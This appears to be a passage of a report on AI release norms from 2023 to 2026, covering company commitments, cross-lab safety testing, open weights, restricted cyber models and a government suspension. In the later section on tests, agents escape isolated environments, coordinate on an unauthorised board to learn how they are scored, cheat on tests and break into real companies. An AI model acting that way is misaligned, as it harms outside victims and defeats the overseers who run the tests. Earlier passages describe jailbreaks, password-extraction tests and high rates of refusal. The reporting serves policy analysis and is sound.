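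In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

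The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies on zero. (The article elsewhere gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and, as it also reports, none scored above 67.)

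The results on information sharing matter because companies that don't share what they learn about risks may each have to discover the same harms. All 16 companies had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which gave them a forum for sharing information. But Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven companies that a forum they belonged to had actually passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

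These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Some scores were also too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the 16 made no models that produced either.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the other companies. The Forum may have helped, since it published guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports, and the study could not show what any company would have done without the commitments. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments, and would try to do so with outside auditors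 in its Accord of 2026.

A broader measure shows that companies became less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about how they built, tested and distributed their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

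Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new questions and new companies, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six developers. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the highest scorers.

The five Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Developers disclosed particularly little about how people used their models after release and what effects this had. Without that information, researchers cannot study AI releases the way King and Lenox studied chemical plants.

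### Telling rivals about dangers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share what they learned, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum began by arranging for researchers at other companies to hear about some members' findings, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three kinds of information that members can share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act without human control. Sharing is voluntary and only members take part. The announcement mentions no penalty for a company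 that withholds a discovery.

The agreement focuses on threats to national security and public safety. This focus makes it easier for competitors to cooperate, since lawyers had to make sure their talks did not break antitrust law. It also leaves out many of the harms that developers are most likely to rediscover separately, such as false medical advice or sexual images of real people.

Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies. It did not say how many reports members had exchanged or how many faults they had fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how much duplicated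 work the agreement has saved. In May 2026 the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still called for clearer legal protections to encourage companies to share.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini were capable of reasoning, which means working through a problem in written steps before answering.

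OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models obeyed a developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against the people using them. In one test, the developer gave the model a secret password and a simulated attacker tried to extract it. Both Claude models matched the perfect score of OpenAI's o3. In another, OpenAI put 60 prohibited questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms. The Claude models were most easily fooled when a harmful question asked how people had done something in the past. o3 resisted that trick better and failed mainly on requests that were encoded, translated into a less common language or disguised in several ways at once.

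The companies had also made different trade-offs in handling uncertainty. The Claude models declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but invented more facts.

Anthropic used automated agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations and wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had a reason to behave badly. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, states that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks, and often needed little persuasion. Anthropic judged o3 better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. It also found that some models, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, first questioned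 a simulated user's delusions but eventually endorsed them.

If companies waste effort by finding problems separately, each should have learned something new from the other. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's results mostly matched problems it was already working on, such as flattery of users and cooperation with misuse. It named no serious fault that was new to it, but it valued Anthropic's tests in areas it had not concentrated on, such as whether a model would report its employer's crimes. For Anthropic, the clearest lessons were Claude's weakness to questions about the past and the drawbacks of declining so many questions, though it may have known of both already.

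The exercise also exposed flaws in both companies' tests. OpenAI used an automatic grader to decide whether a model had resisted a jailbreak. When its staff read the answers, they found that the grader often marked tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude than with OpenAI's models. These errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test. Anthropic's methods had a similar bias, because they did not suit the way OpenAI's reasoning models normally work and because Claude scored many of the results. A company that tests only its own models might never notice such problems, but they would matter a great deal to a standards body that wanted to use one test for every company's models.

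The exercise modestly supports shared harm discovery. Separate teams found different weaknesses, as expected from independent tests, but many of their findings overlapped. The exercise involved only two companies over one summer, and all the models were already public, so the results could improve only later releases. It did not include OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out that August.

Cooperation also depended on both companies' continued goodwill. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the events were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he hoped OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

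### What companies may do if a rival releases first

The safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves show how far they were willing to hold back alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

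Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gained a similar clause in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because this would add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate all developers. The original policy, of September 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Google DeepMind warned more generally in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

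There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, one company's safeguards protect few people, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. A company might also be more willing to promise strict safeguards if it knows that the promise will not put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

Several companies can reason this way at once. Suppose that one reckless release creates a 2 per cent chance of a disaster, and that each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but five such companies together raise the risk by half, to 3 per cent. OpenAI's conditions limit this by requiring it to stay safer than the other developer, but that is not very demanding if the other developer has no safeguards.

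Askell and colleagues described repeated games in which the threat of retaliation can deter companies from breaking a norm. Relaxing safeguards is a poor form of retaliation because it harms the public more than the company that broke the norm. This retaliation also depends on each company's private assessment of its rival. A company that underestimates a competitor's precautions may lower its own and give a third company a reason to do the same.

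The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no explicit exception for a rival's behaviour. But companies set their own thresholds and could revise them if they explained why, so they could add the exception themselves. A critic quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) thought that all the leading developers "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

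The EU Code adopts similar reasoning for its security requirements. It exempts a model from them if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a worse model than the one available free, so the exemption saves companies pointless expense. It also lets a single open-weight release remove a legal safeguard from other companies' weaker models.

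### The dispute over open weights

The most serious disagreement about release in these years was over whether developers should publish the weights of their strongest models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected models soon that might help people build biological weapons or attack power grids, and they argued that some of these would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

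Seger and colleagues also argued that a familiar defence of open software, that publishing code lets many people find and repair its flaws, would apply less well to such models. Attackers who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards and study it for weaknesses, while repairs are slow, expensive and hard to distribute. They argued that structured access could give researchers much of what they needed, and that giving the public a say in how developers govern AI could spread power without releasing weights. They also called for common standards on which parts of a model developers could publish, and thought governments might need to enforce them through licences, liability or fines.

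Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors responded to such concerns in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They agreed that open weights carry distinctive risks, but objected that researchers often showed only that an open model could do something harmful, without showing that it made the harm more likely. Bommasani and another co-author, Percy Liang, had helped to propose the review board two years earlier.

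"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out what an assessment of marginal risk should include. It should identify the threat, estimate how serious it already is without open models, and describe the existing defences. It should then give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. For example, criminals could already write convincing fraudulent emails without a model, and email providers already filter them, so the danger of a model that writes them depends on how many more would get through.

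Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier research on misuse, including disinformation and biological weapons, and found most of it too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. They thought there was better evidence that open image generators had increased the number of sexual images made without the subject's consent.

They also gave reasons to value openness. When a few companies control access, they decide what everyone else's AI may do. Open weights let other people make different choices, let researchers examine a model without its developer's permission, and reduce the chance that one fault affects every product built on the same few models. The concern about a few companies having control is also an objection to a single release norm, which might entrench the companies that helped write it.

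Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares a release with. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success using a search engine, 2 per cent using a hosted model with imperfect safeguards and 3 per cent using an open-weight model. Releasing the weights adds two percentage points compared with the search engine, one compared with the hosted model, and almost nothing if someone else has already published an equally capable model.

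The results of the 2025 cross-evaluation support both sides. GPT-4.1 helped with simulated requests about weapons, so people should not assume that hosted models are safe. But OpenAI could respond by improving its hosted models' safeguards, which it could not have done for copies of an open-weight model.

The two groups were also writing partly about different periods, as Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence on existing models, while Seger and colleagues wanted rules ready before more dangerous ones arrived. A lack of evidence is a good reason not to restrict existing models, but a weaker reason to publish a much stronger model that nobody has studied. In July 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, took a position between the two. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to monitor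 the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The dispute continued in 2026, when AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported on an open letter defending the importance of open-weight models.

### Developers who kept publishing

While researchers debated open weights, Meta published several generations of its Llama models, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, which gave other developers strong models to build on. Meta also signed the White House and Seoul commitments and joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, but none of these arrangements prohibited open weights. A rule against publishing weights would probably have kept Meta out, so the companies had shared norms on testing but none on whether to publish weights, which was the hardest decision to reverse.

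In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as the one OpenAI had released to paying customers the month before. Its licence let anyone alter and sell it. Alibaba published its Qwen 3 models in April, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published Kimi K2 in July. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments and did not belong to the Forum. Both had signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association in December 2024, but these did not stop them publishing weights.

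Developers that published their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30. Outsiders could examine those three companies' models directly but knew little about how the companies had trained them or assessed their dangers.

An agreement among American companies therefore had the same gap in coverage as the gene synthesis consortium. Restraint by the leading companies could still give other people time to prepare. If open-weight models were six months behind the best hosted ones, withholding the weights of a dangerous model provided about six months, which helped only if somebody used the time. The length of the delay depended on how quickly other developers caught up, which the companies holding back could not control.

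Rivalry also affected companies that had kept their weights private. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It justified the release partly by comparing the models' dangerous capabilities with those of open models already available, including Chinese ones. By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called open-source AI the path forward in 2024, but wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

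The AI Act was the only arrangement described here that could bind developers that refused to join. Its rules on the most advanced models apply to both open weights and hosted services, and to Chinese as well as American companies that offer such models in Europe. The AI Office can fine a company that breaks those rules or order it to stop distributing a model. But by the time it acts, people inside and outside Europe may have copied an open model's weights.

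## Restricted models, a government suspension and repeated incidents, January to September 2026

By 2025 several developers had written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model first. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Over the next seven months it withheld one model, although no agreement required it to, and the US government forced two of its newer models offline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

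### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and a list of stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

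Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

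In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had expected clear thresholds, but its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company probably could not implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

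Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead disappears |
| Every close competitor has shown that it has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

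The promises to delay apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. They don't cover the case that worried Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The promise in the middle row applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all its competitors, so a single secretive one is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

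Conditional promises like these work best when companies can see what their rivals are doing, as Askell and colleagues assumed, but AI developers mostly cannot. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic could have kept the old promise in name by loosely defining the higher safety levels it had not yet written, and abandoning the promise openly was more honest. But the change also gave rivals a reason to expect that other burdensome promises would be abandoned too.

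### Who got Mythos Preview

Six weeks later Anthropic did hold a model back, although none of the thresholds in its February policy concerned cyberattacks. On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

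Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model to make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive. It expected other developers, some of whom might not be careful, to have similar models before long. It therefore had no plans for a general release, and gave the model to organisations that could repair important software first. Its 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

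The partners would search their own systems and widely used free software for flaws and test their defences with simulated attacks. They would share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company also offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support free software.

OpenAI expanded a similar programme a week later. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who verified their identity. People in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's current model that refused fewer security tasks. OpenAI wanted to decide access by objective criteria, automated where possible, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Even so, it first gave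 GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

The case for Anthropic's approach is that fixing a flaw before attackers find it protects everyone who uses the software. Fixes from only fifty organisations can reach billions of devices if those organisations include the makers of the main operating systems and browsers. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the partners, considered the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

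Anthropic had nevertheless decided alone who would get protection first, and it favoured large American technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on 2 June that the first group had included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Hospitals and water companies with outdated software had been as exposed in April as they were in June. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries, and estimated that for most of the new organisations, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

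Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools, so even the larger programme reached well under one per cent of them. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could at least have published its criteria and heard appeals from organisations left out.

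The two companies' methods later became more alike. In October Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access, to which any qualifying security team could apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into it. By then two leading developers were giving vetted defenders access and everyone else a more restricted version. This was not yet a release norm in the full sense, because neither developer had a way to hold the other to it.

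### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released the first comparable model, GPT-5.5, about two weeks before 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). That was a little over two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. On 30 April Willison (2026) highlighted tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

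GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview exactly. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.5 also refused by default to write code that exploited a flaw. OpenAI relaxed this safeguard only for people it had verified, so a criminal could not get everything a Glasswing partner had simply by signing up. But Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well when its users gave it more help.

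Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, matter more here. On 13 June the Chinese company Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld's *Alert* described as roughly level with Mythos at finding flaws in targeted tests. In July, however, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as a Claude model from February on a wider set of tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November in simulated attacks. That put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders, down from six to ten months in 2025.

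Spotting a flaw in code is a small part of breaking into a company, so the results conflict less than they seem to. British and American government testers found the same pattern in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

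| Model | Release | Compared with Mythos Preview or similar models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Late April, hosted with safeguards | Comparable in AISI's tests |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June, open weights | Close at finding flaws, well behind in full attacks |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with weights due by 27 July | Well behind the strongest American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Defenders therefore had a little over two weeks before a comparable hosted model was on general sale, but more than three months before anyone could download one equally good at carrying out complete attacks. If the gap of four to seven months held, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match April's large advances.

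By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the slow part, and an unrepaired flaw still leaves users exposed. The number of repairs that reached users before comparable models spread would therefore be a better measure of Project Glasswing than the number of flaws found.

### The government suspends Fable 5

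On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, had fewer. Anthropic was staging the release by how much of the model's ability each group could use, rather than by model size as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019.

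A separate program was supposed to detect requests to Fable 5 for help in risky areas such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, attributed the timing of the release to greater confidence in these safeguards. The company had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, and GPT-5.5 was already on the market. Outsiders had no agreed test to determine whether the safeguards were ready or the company was rushing.

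At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

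The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the reported method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow example justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

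The report had come from researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that when the company repeated their work, several weaker models identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

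On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, although it considered the repair unnecessary on safety grounds. The filter also refused harmless programming requests more often than before, which made the model less useful to users.

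### A dispute without a threshold

US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Neither side had settled in advance what result would make the model acceptable, or what later discovery would justify withdrawing it. The government seems to have worried that someone could get around the safeguards. Anthropic made the marginal risk argument, asking how much more an attacker would gain by doing so than by using another model. Both could have accepted the same test results and still disagreed about the suspension.

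Without a threshold, the government used a legal power that did not fit the problem. The order covered only foreigners, although a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. It applied to two Anthropic models, although Anthropic said its competitors' models could do the same things. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence, and those outside the United States were still waiting to get it back when the controls ended. The order could work only on a hosted service. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that let anyone use it, and American officials could not recall the copies.

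The dispute was also political. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials may have had good reasons that they could not publish. But when a government explains neither its evidence nor its standard, other developers cannot learn what they should do differently, and the public cannot tell whether the government acted for safety or to punish the company.

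A government veto reduces the risk that an overly optimistic developer will release a harmful model. In the earlier model of independent errors, a lone developer releases a harmful model 16 per cent of the time and a beneficial one 84 per cent of the time. If a government with equally good judgement must also approve, the figures fall to about 2.5 and 71 per cent. The veto prevents most harmful releases, but it also blocks about one in six of the beneficial models that the developer would have released. Better evidence could reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas a second opinion based on secret criteria only makes release less likely.

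The suspension may also have made companies warier of sharing the weaknesses they find in models. Amazon's researchers reported one, and the report led to a worldwide shutdown. A company that finds a similar weakness in a partner's model, or in its own, might now hesitate to put it in writing.

Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft had four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could learn the method. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A score could help the two sides describe a problem in the same terms, but the draft did not specify what score would justify a suspension or who would decide.

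Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted the resulting rules written into law and applied to all leading developers, but until then the arrangement depended only on its own promises to the government.

### Tests that reached real targets

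Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack a practice target, usually on a network that is supposed to be isolated from real systems. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that some of these tests had reached the outside world.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

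Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also contributed by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

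Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported by CNN in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and The Indian Express in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also disclosed that agents in one of its routine security tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later identified Mythos 5 as the model behind an attempted attack through the software supply chain.

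| Who ran the test | What the models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | By August |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta | Entered another company's systems | By August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | By September |
| AISI | Acted against real people and organisations | By late September |

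The incidents at these organisations look like a clear example of duplicated harm discovery, since each organisation learned that a practice attack could become a real one only after other people had been harmed. A warning might have helped, because a developer that knew of Anthropic's mistake could have checked its own network connections in an afternoon and trained or instructed its models to stop when a target looked real. The same warning would have helped less with OpenAI's agents, which had found a way to communicate and work together, because someone who corrected the network settings could still have overlooked the message board.

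Warnings also have to arrive in time, and at least one was slow. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins with a private report, which in this case took about three months. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's own records therefore contained evidence of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had recognised it.

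It is harder to establish how many incidents an earlier warning would have prevented. The date a company discloses an incident does not show when its test went wrong, and some of the tests may have taken place before OpenAI had anything to report. Most of the disclosures came within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, perhaps because the publicity led other developers to search their own records. If so, sharing helped them find past harm but came too late to prevent it.

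AISI had already published general warnings. In March it published a test of whether agents could escape from the sealed environments in which researchers run them. In April it described an agent that had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff from inside such an environment, despite precautions. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. AISI still had an incident of its own. Its staff knew that agents might escape, but evidently not which of their own arrangements would fail, so a detailed account of a particular failure would probably have been more useful than another general warning.

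The four companies could also have warned one another privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did. A warning also does not guarantee that the problem will be fixed. In late September AISI reported that in simulations a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

Most release norms that developers had discussed since 2019 would not have applied to these incidents, because the harm to Hugging Face and the other victims came from tests rather than from a member of the public misusing a released model. Developers run such tests largely to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the 2023 White House commitments had called for more of them. A norm that requires testing before release but includes no containment rules could therefore increase the risk to outsiders.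 AISI's case shows that containment rules would have to cover independent testers as well as developers.

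## Attempts to build a shared standards body, September to December 2026

When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it and Anthropic had not agreed on a test for whether the model was fit to release. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to write such tests for all the leading developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted it to screen the most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. By December three companies were planning a standards body of their own, six had signed an accord with the White House, and members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block a release.

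### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under a federal supervisor. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire leading specialists and run large tests on expensive computers. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

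The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that made a model "frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and to look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

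The rules would cover hosted and open-weight models from any country, but would exempt models below the threshold, such as those from most startups and universities. Review before release matters most for open weights, since nobody can recall them. But a rule about the American market would not stop a foreign developer from posting weights on a site abroad, where Americans could download them.

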